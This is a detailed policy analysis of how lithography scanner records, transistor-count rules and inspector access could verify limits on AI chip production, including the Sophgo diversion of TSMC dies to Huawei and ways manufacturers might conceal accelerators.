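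BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved packaging companies. It chose them based on evidence such as their compliance history and ownership. An authorised designer, which hasn't been through this vetting, must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers lower-risk, and can't have a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. The foundry must also send BIS a quarterly report on each authorised designer, with product names and the quantities sold.

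The basic transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The same numbers appear in the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 to correct the table of licence requirements. Under one paragraph of that version, foundries are to presume that chips below 30 billion transistors are controlled, which seems backwards. The explanation published with the January rule applies the presumption to chips above the limit, which makes much more sense.

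*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that foundries need these attestations for all logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, whether or not the chips are controlled. BIS therefore accepted that its first test would flag many ordinary products. An agreement on chip production could use scanner records in the same way, to decide which wafers need an explanation, but the explanation would have to come from another source.

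### How large is a die with 30 billion transistors?

BIS gives foundries a simple way to estimate the count:

estimated transistors = density of the process × die area

Real chips rarely reach the full density the process allows, so the estimate may be much too high. BIS accepts this because a die estimated to be below the limit almost certainly is. For borderline cases, the foundry can use standard software to count the transistors in the chip's layout file (GDS).

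The estimate multiplies a die's area by the transistor density of its process, which is about 138 million per square millimetre for TSMC's N5. A die on N5 therefore reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at 217 mm². The same calculation gives the 814 mm² H100 about 112 billion transistors, 40% more than the 80 billion it has. At the H100's actual density of about 98 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would fill about 305 mm².

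| Process | Density (million per mm²) | Die area at 30 billion transistors (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | 36 | 833 |
| Intel 14 nm | 54 | 556 |
| TSMC N7 | 91 | 330 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | 265 |
| TSMC N5 | 138 | 217 |
| TSMC N3E | 215 | 140 |

At 16 nm, a single die would have to fill almost the whole 858 mm² exposure field to reach the transistor limit, so nearly every single-die product on that process falls below it. On N3E, a die only slightly larger than a current phone processor, which measures 126 mm², can exceed the limit.

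The result also depends on whose density figure the foundry uses. Published figures for N5 range from 138 to 185 million transistors per square millimetre. The estimate for a 200 mm² die would be 28 billion transistors with the lower figure and 37 billion with the higher one. An agreement that used this method would need to fix a density for each process.

### Ordinary chips above the limit, and AI chips below it

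Many chips that aren't AI accelerators exceed 30 billion transistors. The estimates below use the die areas and process densities already given, and apply N5's density to the whole 5 nm family.

| Chip | Use | Logic area in the package (mm²) | Estimated transistors (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC Genoa | Server processor | 1,261 | 162 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | Server processor | About 1,600 | 160 |
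| Nvidia GB202 | Gaming and workstation GPU | About 750 | 104 |
| Intel Stratix 10 GX 10M | FPGA | About 1,400 | 76 |
| Apple M1 Max | Laptop processor | 420 | 58 |
| Nvidia NVSwitch, third generation | Network switch | 294 | 41 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Phone processor | 126 | 27 |

All but the phone processor exceed even the 40-billion limit. This doesn't make them controlled chips, because AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Apple are approved designers and can attest to performance instead. A start-up that BIS had neither approved nor authorised might have more trouble with a similar laptop processor.

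The opposite error is more worrying for an agreement on AI chips. BIS considers a chip very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packaging company confirms that it is below the limit. But a smaller version of the H100, with 30 billion transistors on 305 mm² and the same performance per square millimetre, would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is above 4,800.

The foundry's cruder estimate would flag that die, because it is larger than 217 mm². It wouldn't flag a 200 mm² die on N5, which would have a TPP of about 3,900. That smaller die would also be a controlled chip if its designer intended it for data centres, because its performance density is far above 5.92. A real chip might not scale down so neatly, and buyers may prefer bigger ones. Still, the count is a filter for the most likely AI chips, and a determined designer could probably stay below it.

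### Could scanner records check an attestation?

An inspector could repeat the foundry's estimate by identifying the process family from the sequence of exposures and getting the die area from metrology marks or a finished wafer.

Suppose a foundry attests that a single-die package made on N5 contains 25 billion transistors. At 138 million per square millimetre, they need at least 181 mm². If the die measures only 150 mm², it cannot hold that many on N5, so the attested figure is wrong, though the chip is still below the limit. If the die measures 324 mm², the estimate is 45 billion, but the attestation could still be true, because 25 billion transistors on that area would be 77 million per square millimetre, somewhat less dense than the H100. The inspector could not prove that the foundry had lied, but would have good reason to ask for a count from the GDS file.

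Misreading the records can easily change the result. On N5, a single die filling an 18 by 18 mm field would be well above the limit, but two dies sharing that field would each have 22 billion transistors, which is below it. Confusing two processes can also change the result, since a 250 mm² die has an estimated 23 billion transistors on N7 and 35 billion on N5.

The biggest gap is that the limit applies to the combined transistor count of all the dies in the finished package. Each of the eight compute chiplets in AMD's MI300X has an estimated 16 billion transistors, so a single chiplet appears to be under the limit, although the package is far above it. The fab may not know how many dies the customer plans to combine, so an inspector also needs the packaging company's records. BIS relies on packaging companies for the same reason.

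The quarterly reports on authorised designers could provide a second check. If a foundry reports selling 100,000 of a certain chip, the number of wafers printed with that chip's reticle set should be roughly consistent with that figure, after allowing for defective dies and unfinished wafers.

### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had made an important processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators. Huawei had been under strict US export restrictions since 2020. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), signed by its chairman, John Moolenaar, gives the fullest public account. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

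The letter values the wafers at about $500 million and says that Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, so neither independently supports the other, but they are compatible. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, Sophgo would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², the estimated size of the Ascend die, so the total would be about four million dies before subtracting defective ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), writes more cautiously of "potentially millions" of chips.

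There doesn't appear to be a public account of what TSMC learned from Sophgo's design files. A foundry needs the layout to have reticles made, but TSMC's engineers may not have worked out what the circuit was for, or even had permission to try.

The die's size was a clue that required no circuit analysis. If TSMC made the die on N7, the density method gives about 61 billion transistors, twice the 2025 limit. That is also above the old threshold of 50 billion, but the old warning sign required HBM too. A foundry that only made the wafers might not have known about the memory, and some of the dies may have been made before the warning sign was introduced.

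TechInsights could examine the die because it was in a Huawei product, but by then TSMC had already supplied the wafers. The die could show who had manufactured it but wouldn't normally show who had ordered it, so connecting it to Sophgo required other evidence.

### Two separate mistakes

TSMC may not have realised that it was making a controlled accelerator. Recognising the die as one should have been enough to stop the shipments, even if TSMC believed that Sophgo wanted the chips for itself. Since October 2022, exporting a chip above the US performance limit to China has required a licence, whoever the buyer is.

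TSMC also failed to identify Huawei as the real customer. The restrictions on Huawei covered more than AI accelerators, so even an accurate description of the die would not have been enough to establish that an order was allowed.

Scanner records would probably have shown a large die on an advanced process, but they would not have revealed a customer's hidden partners. After the teardown, reticle codes could have shown how many other wafers carried the same die, but someone first had to find one of those dies in Huawei's possession.

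Identifying the product matters more than identifying the customer for a limit on AI chip production, because an accelerator counts towards the limit whoever ordered it. The customer becomes important when inspectors have to track the chips after they leave the fab.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo soon after the discovery, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, according to an April 2025 Reuters report relayed by the Dutch technology site Tweakers. The report also says TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more. In his letter of August 2026, Moolenaar still describes the penalty as a possibility and adds that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. TSMC and the US government don't appear to have announced a settlement.

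### What happened to the rule?

BIS wrote the foundry rule to prevent another case like Sophgo's, but for much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear whether the licence requirement still applied. The worldwide licence requirement came from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce that measure. Warren argues that this accidentally removed the licence requirement that the foundry rule depended on. Moolenaar also wanted BIS to clarify this, but he wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule.

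The confusion grew in May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect because the office can't make BIS enforce anything. BIS issued guidance on May 31 and June 17, but Warren complains that neither document dealt with foundries. In June, two senators asked for tighter rules to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

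Two other changes in 2026 did not alter the basic method. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licences for certain chips sold to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. This affects only who may buy a known AI chip. In April, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), another BIS rule, moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31. Under the original terms, designers who missed the deadline would have lost their authorised status, and those who met it would have kept that status for only 180 days after applying.

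The largest change took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Israeli designers, for example, can't become authorised, so they need full approval.

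The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the presumption still starts at 16/14 nm and still involves a transistor count. But designers located in China and other listed countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer rebut it unless they are approved or authorised, even if a trusted packaging company confirms a low transistor count. BIS has in effect given more weight to who designed the chip and less to physical evidence about the product. This is a reasonable response to Sophgo's deception about the customer, but it is less useful to an inspector who has to identify a wafer.

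The change may already have affected many ordinary chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing *Nikkei Asia*, reports that TSMC paused several shipments while it checked whether Chinese and other designers complied. TSMC hasn't confirmed this. A source told *Nikkei Asia* that the rule affects phone processors and self-driving chips as well as data-centre chips. An agreement that stopped every advanced wafer until somebody proved its purpose would probably cause similar delays, unless inspectors could quickly clear products they had already identified.

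## Which inferences survive if the manufacturer wants to hide the product?

A manufacturer can mislead an inspector without falsifying any records, by changing the chip or the way the fab makes it. Evidence about the process node is fairly hard to defeat this way, because fine dimensions force the fab to use certain machines and settings. Evidence about the product is much easier to defeat. This is a problem for an agreement on AI chips, because a manufacturer could hide accelerators in a fab known to make 5 nm phone processors without needing to disguise the node.

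The table ranks the indicators roughly from the cheapest to alter to the most expensive.

| Indicator | What the manufacturer could change | Main cost | Mostly evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, layer and product names | The wording | Almost nothing | Product |
| Reticle codes | The codes, or the number of reticle sets | Almost nothing for codes; new reticles for extra sets | Product |
| Dose | Resist or bake | New tests, perhaps a slower scanner | Node, weakly |
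| Number of wiring layers | Extra layers on other products | Scanner time and materials | Product |
| Die size | Chiplets or mixed fields | Packaging, design and performance | Product |
| Pupil | A shape that suits the pattern less well | Focus, contrast and yield | Node |
| Wavelength, NA and minimum number of fine exposures | The chip's dimensions | Much more silicon, and a slower chip | Node |

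### Names, codes and extra layers

A fab can name its recipes and reticles at random and still keep accurate records. The inspector could still group wafers by reticle set, unless the manufacturer ordered a second set for the same chip and never used both on one wafer. At the 2007 prices in Haskins and Xia, a second set would cost a few million dollars at most. Comparing a sample chip from each set would still show that both sets make the same chip.

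Changing the dose takes more work, because engineers have to test a new resist on every layer that uses it. The change does little to hinder the inspector, since dose was already weak evidence.

The manufacturer could also hide its accelerators by changing its other wafers. A fab can't leave out exposures that a chip needs, but it can always add more. If its phone processors had as many wiring layers as its accelerators, the number of layers would no longer help to tell them apart. This would add at least 18 exposures to a wafer that otherwise needs 80, an increase of over 20%.

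### Small dies can save money

Splitting an accelerator into chiplets removes the large die, the best clue in the field layout. Whether this costs the manufacturer anything depends mainly on defects. If defects fall at random and one is enough to ruin a die, then

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

The research institute Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has a 137 mm² die. If 70% of these dies work, the defect density is about 0.26 per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies made on the same process would work.

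The table applies the formula to three ways of dividing 800 mm² of logic. The lowest defect density is the one *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) assumes for TSMC's 7 nm process soon after mass production began. The highest is the default in *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplets.

| Layout | Yield at 0.13 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.26 | Yield at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die of 800 mm² | 35% | 12% | 2% |
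| Two dies of 400 mm² | 59% | 35% | 14% |
| Eight dies of 100 mm² | 88% | 77% | 61% |

Chiplets need extra circuits to communicate with each other, which Feng and Ma put at 10% of the area, and packaging can fail. For one test design in *DT-MATCH* (2026), 75% of the packages work if the factory combines dies at random, and 98% if software chooses which dies go together. Even with the extra area and only 75% of packages working, two chiplets would give about 75% more working processors per wafer than one large die at a defect density of 0.26, and about 9% more at 0.13.

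A manufacturer using an immature process may choose small dies even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Huawei seems to have done so. Its Ascend 910C accelerator has two dies of about 665 mm², while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because Huawei now depends more on SMIC. Two of the newer dies could fit in one exposure field, and each is slightly smaller than Apple's M1 Max laptop processor.

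Other costs can still make chiplets uneconomical. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* compares one large die with two chiplets on a $17,000 wafer. The chiplets give 39.5 products per wafer instead of 30, which saves $136 of silicon per product, but SemiAnalysis argues that they can cost more overall once scanner throughput is counted. Dies that fill the scanner's field poorly need more exposures, which lowers throughput. Chiplets also add design costs, and Feng and Ma calculate that splitting an 800 mm² processor on a 5 nm process pays off only at about two million units. Their model leaves out performance and power, which chiplets usually make worse.

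Putting an accelerator and several phone processors on the same reticle would also make the die size harder to infer from the records. All the dies on a wafer go through the same exposures, so the phone processors would have the accelerator's extra wiring layers whether or not they used them. The fab would also have to make the two products in a fixed ratio. With one 400 mm² accelerator and three phone processors per field, 100,000 accelerators would come with about 300,000 phone chips before defects, which a large phone maker could easily use. An inspector looking at the wafer would see the unusual pattern of streets between the dies.

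The manufacturer can even make a count of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) less reliable by using other memory. According to Epoch AI, one version of the Ascend 950 probably uses ordinary low-power memory, which gives the same compute die a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second instead of the 4 terabytes per second it has with HBM. This version makes up about half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei apparently chose this memory because HBM was in short supply, but an inspector who relied on HBM deliveries would still miss those chips.

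### What a misleading pupil costs

Suppose a fab prints lines at an 80 nm pitch on an immersion scanner. The best dipole has its poles at a sigma of 0.89. The fab could move the poles to mislead an inspector, but only between 0.79 and 1. Below 0.79, the first diffraction order misses the lens and no pattern prints, and above 1, the poles are outside the lens. An inspector who applied the dipole formula to any pair of small poles within that range would therefore estimate a pitch between 71 and 91 nm.

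Moving the poles to 0.80 would raise the inspector's estimate by 9 nm, to 89 nm, but the fab would lose much of its focus margin. When the wafer is out of focus, the stripes from the two poles would shift in opposite directions and blur each other. For water with a refractive index of 1.44, the standard optical formulas give a 21% loss of contrast at 50 nm out of focus and 76% at 100 nm. With the poles at 0.89, this loss would be zero.

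It could instead leave the poles in place and add light elsewhere in the pupil that sends only one beam into the lens. For equal lines and gaps, the contrast is

contrast = 1.27f ÷ (1 + 0.41f)

where f is the share of the light that sends two beams into the lens. If f falls from 1 to 0.5, the contrast drops from 0.91 to 0.53, and the same small error in dose changes the linewidth about 1.7 times as much.

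The illuminator also controls polarisation, the direction in which the light's electric field vibrates. Biswas and Brueck found in simulations that the wrong polarisation substantially reduces contrast at an NA of 1.3. In that case, the contrast is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the beams inside the resist. For an 80 nm pitch and a typical refractive index of 1.7, the beams cross at almost exactly 90 degrees, so they would leave almost no pattern.

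Layers with many pitches are harder to calculate, but experiments support the same conclusion. Semiconductor Digest's *Low-k1 imaging for contacts and lines using immersion ArF* (2005) reports tests at imec of five illumination settings, each at a dense pitch and at a forbidden pitch. Immersion generally increased the depth of focus by 40–100%, but with one extreme four-pole setting it couldn't produce a good process window at the forbidden pitch. *Reduced basis method for source mask optimization* (2010) simulates contact holes with two combinations of pupil and reticle, one with a large process window and one with almost none. The reticles also differ, so the pupil may account for only part of the gap.

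EUV leaves even less room for a poor choice at fine pitches. According to *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024), the image's edges become much less steep as the pitch shrinks, even in perfect focus.

Disguising the pitch would hurt production more than avoiding a match with a known pupil. A fab could optimise a freeform pupil again and get a different map with little loss of yield. The inspector should therefore treat a failed match as a reason to ask questions, and rely on the limits that the optics impose on pitch.

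### What the dimensions fix

Once the designer has chosen the dimensions, the fab has only a few ways to print them. Wires at a 28 nm pitch, for example, need one EUV exposure, at least three interleaved immersion exposures, or one immersion exposure with spacers and cuts. Whichever method the fab chooses, the log will record fine exposures.

To avoid them, the manufacturer would have to use coarser dimensions. At the density of TSMC's 16 nm process, a circuit that fills 800 mm² on N5 would need about 3,070 mm², or four dies close to the largest size a scanner can print. It would also be slower or use more power. US rules still count 16 nm as an advanced node, so the manufacturer would need an even older process to escape suspicion altogether.

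### Exposures on machines outside the monitored set

These inferences all assume that the inspector has the wafer's whole history. A fab could print some layers on an unmonitored scanner, and the records from the monitored scanners would then be accurate but incomplete.

The overhead track between SMIC's two fabs shows how easily this could happen. Patel and colleagues also describe Pengjin, a start-up that was free to import nearly all advanced Western equipment and was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker on the US trade blacklist. They add that companies can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later. They infer sharing from the buildings' locations and don't document any wafers crossing between them, but an inspector would have to take the possibility seriously.

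One hidden immersion scanner making 2.4 million passes a year could print four layers on each of 600,000 wafers. The inspector could still group those wafers, because their other layers would use the product's own reticles. The fab could use the hidden scanner to conceal a particular clue, such as the cuts that indicate spacer patterning or the wires that join neighbouring fields. To hide the whole reticle set, it would have to print most of the layers away from the monitored scanners.

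Gaps in the record can also leave traces. If a monitored scanner aligns a layer to marks that no recorded exposure printed, an exposure is missing from the record. The fab could hide the gap by aligning both the hidden layer and the next one to older marks. But this would make the alignment error between those two layers about 1.4 times as large as if one were aligned directly to the other, assuming the errors are independent. On a layer with a tolerance of 2 nm, that would probably reduce yield somewhat. The inspector should also be suspicious of a wafer whose record has fine wiring but no transistor layers, or stops after the transistors.

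A wafer that never passes through a monitored scanner leaves no record to analyse. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because they are too large and complex to build covertly, and expects this to hold for some years. The argument is weaker for a few undeclared scanners beside a declared fab, which can supply all the other equipment. Small sites could also be a gap. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that companies linked to Huawei are building pilot lines, some aimed at nodes more advanced than 10 nm.

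An agreement would therefore need to treat connected or neighbouring fabs as one site, and to count blank wafers going in and finished wafers coming out. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that no single technique gives enough protection against the related problem of tampering during production, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

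### Would the cost deter a manufacturer?

Concealment that wastes wafers reduces output, which is a serious loss for a manufacturer that needs volume and has no spare capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's fabs were running at 93.7% of capacity and couldn't meet demand. But that figure covers all of SMIC's processes, and much of the quarter's growth came from simpler chips.

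A state may not care about the cost. Patel and colleagues think China's advanced logic fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but they also think those subsidies are tiny compared with the ones for electric cars, steel and solar power. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relay a *Financial Times* report that a yield of nearly 40% made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, so Huawei had apparently been making the chips at a loss until then. The yield figure is less certain, because the report says SMIC made the chip, whereas a teardown found dies from TSMC.

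Which view is right probably depends on the number of chips. Suppose each accelerator needs two 665 mm² dies, a wafer holds 80 of them, and the defect density is 0.26 per square centimetre. About 18% of the dies would work, enough for seven accelerators per wafer. Suppose also that concealment halves the yield.

| Accelerators per year | Wafers per month without concealment | Wafers per month with concealment |
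|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a conservative estimate of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below in 2026. Hiding 100,000 accelerators would take 4% of that capacity, and hiding a million would take 40%. *Nikkei*, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, put China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm below 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026. At that level, hiding a million accelerators would take more than the country's entire output.

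Even at high volume, wasted logic wafers matter less if something else limits production. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main bottleneck for Huawei, while Liang and Li emphasize SMIC. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei could lose some logic dies to concealment and still finish as many HBM-based accelerators as its memory supply allows.

The cost of hiding chips is a weaker deterrent if a small number of them is enough to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for dangerous AI may fall over time. A limit meant to stop millions of undeclared accelerators could rely partly on the cost of hiding them, but if the limit is meant to stop 100,000, its drafters should assume that a determined state would pay that cost.

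## What could an inspector learn at each level of access, and what secrets would it cost?

An inspector learns most about the product from reticle codes that never change and from one sample chip per reticle set. Full recipes are the most sensitive part of the scanner record, but they mainly improve the estimate of the process node. The table compares five levels of access, each of which includes everything in the rows above it. The findings assume the records are genuine and cover every scanner the fab uses.

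| Access | Best finding on process node | Best finding on product type | Main source of error | What the fab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine status | The processes the fab is capable of running | None | Advanced scanners can print old chips, and older scanners can print advanced ones | Location and running hours of its machines |
| Field layout and exposure sequence | A family of processes, such as the 5 nm class | A large die makes an accelerator more likely | Chiplets, gaming GPUs and uncertain die edges | Number of layers, use of EUV and speed of production |
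| Anonymous reticle codes | The same, with rework easier to recognise | Which wafers carry the same unnamed chip | Second reticle sets, and codes that don't match the pattern | Number of products and the volume of each |
| Full recipes | Often the particular process, given a reference | Some memory chips, but little more about logic | Freeform pupils and missing references | Pupils, doses and corrections |
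| Full recipes and one measured chip per reticle set | The process, measured on the sample | The type of chip on every wafer in the set | A code that moves to another pattern, or one die sold as two products | The circuit of each sampled chip |

### What ASML can already monitor

ASML already seems to collect machine status for its EUV scanners. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip* reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised concerns with the company that one of these scanners might be in China, where ASML has never had permission to ship them. ASML responded with a document, circulated in Washington, that lists 314 EUV machines in operation, 26 decommissioned and none in China. According to the document, ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity", and customers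 can't move a machine without its help. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML claims to know exactly where all 340 machines are and monitors them online.

These are the company's own claims, and they didn't settle the argument. US officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV components and transport equipment to China, but wouldn't show it. ASML denies any such shipments. The Dutch foreign ministry called the reports rumours in *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), a note on how to answer a member of parliament. An agreement could have the same problem, because even a complete list of machines won't reassure a state that distrusts whoever keeps it.

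ASML's claims, even if accurate, cover only where the machines are and whether they are running. An inspector could use this information to set an upper limit on output, but a very loose one. Suppose a fab has ten EUV scanners, each exposing 135 wafers an hour for 80% of the year. Together they make about 9.5 million passes, enough for 730,000 wafers on a process with 13 EUV layers. If every wafer held 40 good accelerator dies, the fab would make 29 million of them a year. The machine status would be the same if the fab made only phone processors and no accelerators.

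The monitoring also has gaps. If a fab disconnects a scanner, ASML can see that the connection has gone but presumably can't see what the scanner prints afterwards. An agreement could treat an unexplained disconnection as a violation in itself. ASML's document covers only EUV machines, while SMIC makes its advanced chips with DUV. ASML also can't monitor scanners it didn't build. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, although it had not yet produced working chips.

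US policy could reduce what ASML learns about how its machines are used. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict servicing, spare parts and software support for the hundreds of ASML DUV machines already in China. If ASML's engineers stopped visiting those machines, the company would probably learn less about them.

### Would a machine maker report on its customers?

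A 2025 Dutch book by two former Bloomberg journalists, Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, claims that ASML once offered to pass on information about its Chinese customers and be Washington's "eyes and ears in China". ASML allegedly made the offer after selling China more DUV machines than an informal agreement between the Dutch and US governments allowed. *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* (Morales) relays these claims from the news site NL Times.

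ASML denies this in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), which calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". In *ASML deserved better* (2025), the China specialist van der Lugt describes the story of the broken agreement as thinly sourced. The claim is too weak a basis for assuming that ASML would volunteer information about its customers.

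ASML's written statements suggest the opposite. In answers published by NOS (2025), the Dutch public broadcaster, ASML told the news programme *Nieuwsuur* that it never shares information about other companies or customers. It added that suppliers can't judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should come under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. These answers are consistent with ASML monitoring its fleet of scanners, since it can know that a scanner is running without deciding whether the owner should have it.

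An agreement that relied on ASML would therefore need to impose a legal duty to report. The company says it follows whatever rules governments set, so it would probably comply with a Dutch law. But it could face penalties in China, which, according to The Economist, recently gave itself the power to punish foreign companies for complying with US sanctions or export controls. Chinese participation in the agreement would presumably remove that conflict.

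In the same answers, ASML says that the machines it supplies to Chinese chipmakers are old technology that can't make the most advanced chips. An inspector who could see only machine status would also have to infer the type of chip from the type of machine. That inference calls for caution, because SMIC's N+2 process reached the 7 nm class without EUV, and its successor, N+3, is denser.

### Exposure order without the settings

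The sequence of exposures is enough to identify a family of processes, even if the fab withholds the pupils and doses. In the two invented logs from earlier, the exposure counts alone would suggest a 5 nm-class process for wafer A and an advanced process without EUV for wafer B. The inspector could not choose between SMIC's N+2 and N+3 for wafer B, because that choice depends on the position of the poles in the pupil.

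For product type, the inspector would still depend mainly on die size, which chiplets make unreliable.

Much of what the fab reveals here is already for sale in teardown reports, such as the one from TechInsights on the Kirin 9030 Pro. Exact timestamps would also reveal how long the wafer spent in the fab, which a teardown can't show. The fab could replace the timestamps with numbers that preserve the order of the exposures. It could also name the type of scanner instead of the individual machine, but that would make hidden machines harder to notice.

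Wafers from a process still in development are a harder case because no rival can buy the chip yet, so the sequence may reveal next year's process. A fab might ask to exempt these wafers, but the exemption would have to be small. If it covered 500 wafers a month and each could hold 40 good accelerator dies, the fab could make 240,000 undeclared dies a year. To limit the number to 10,000, the agreement could exempt at most 250 wafers a year.

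### Anonymous codes still expose volumes

Reticle codes let the inspector sort wafers by product without learning what the products are. The fab can hide the real codes with a keyed hash, a function that uses a secret key to turn each code into an alias. The same code always gives the same alias, and nobody without the key can work back to the code.

The hash needs a key because, if the fab used an ordinary hash and its codes were six-digit numbers, an outsider could compute the aliases of all one million possible codes in seconds and look up the real ones. To check that the fab hasn't changed an alias, the inspector could occasionally pick a reticle from storage and watch the software recompute its alias. The inspector would notice if the fab changed the key, because every product in the log would seem to disappear on the same day.

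A stable alias still reveals how many wafers each product uses, and an outsider may be able to guess whose product it is. Suppose one group of wafers has small dies and grows to 9,000 wafers a month every summer, before a well-known phone goes on sale. If each wafer yields 450 good dies, the outsider could infer that the phone maker is preparing about four million phones a month, which would be useful to a competitor before the launch.

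The same figures can expose the foundry's yield, which rivals and customers would also like to know. A wafer holds about 500 dies the size of a current phone processor. If the log shows 9,000 wafers a month, and the phone maker later reports sales that required four million chips a month, about 90% of the dies must have worked. The phone maker could use that figure to negotiate a lower price.

The fab could limit the damage by delaying the records for a few months, but inspectors would then discover violations later. It is probably better to let inspectors see current volumes on site and report only the total for accelerators. The fab and its customers would then depend on the inspectors to keep the other details confidential.

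### Process know-how is a separate secret from the design

A foundry's main asset is its knowledge of how to make other companies' chips. TSMC's dispute with SMIC shows how strongly a foundry will defend this knowledge. TSMC sued SMIC in California in 2003 for allegedly taking its manufacturing trade secrets, and SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again, and after a jury found against SMIC in 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and hand over shares. The dispute covered manufacturing know-how in general, so the settlements don't show how much lithography settings alone are worth.

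Recipes are particularly sensitive because little of their content is visible in a finished chip. A laboratory can measure the pitch of the wires, but it can't easily recover the pupil, the dose or the corrections for each field. A rival with the pupils could skip part of the simulation and testing needed to choose them. The corrections would show where the fab's other machines distort the wafer, and perhaps how the fab learned to compensate. The rival would still need to adapt the recipes to its own resist, reticles and scanners.

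The records also contain the scanner maker's secrets, such as how the machine models its own errors. Bloomberg's *How ASML’s big bet on China turned into headaches over data thefts* reports that ASML has already had trouble protecting its data, so the company may object to handing over raw logs even if the fab agrees.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the report by Harack and colleagues, warns that a verification scheme might suit road traffic data but be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Recipes are closer in sensitivity to the formula than to traffic data. An inspector who saw them would get a better estimate of the node and might recognise some memory chips, but would learn little about whether a logic wafer carries accelerators.

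The inspector could get most of the benefit from a summary of the recipe. To tell N+2 from N+3 on wafer B, they only need to know whether the poles for the first fine wiring are near a sigma of 0.9 or 0.55. A program inside the fab could read the recipe and release only that sigma, rounded to the nearest tenth. The number would reveal the approximate exposed pitch, which a rival can often infer from a teardown anyway. For a freeform pupil, the program could report the largest sigma, or whether the pupil matches a reference from the same process.

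Both sides would have to trust the program. The fab would worry that it leaked the recipe, and the inspector would worry that the program had been given the wrong file. Ilhan and colleagues argue that neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data could help overcome the chip industry's opacity. Ilhan works at ASML and collaborates with major chipmakers, according to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile.

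### A sample chip without the recipes

If an inspector has a sample chip tested, anonymous codes are enough to extend the result to the rest of the reticle set. The laboratory could measure the process node at the same time. Full recipes would then be useful mainly for a new product, in the three months or so before its first finished chip is available to test.

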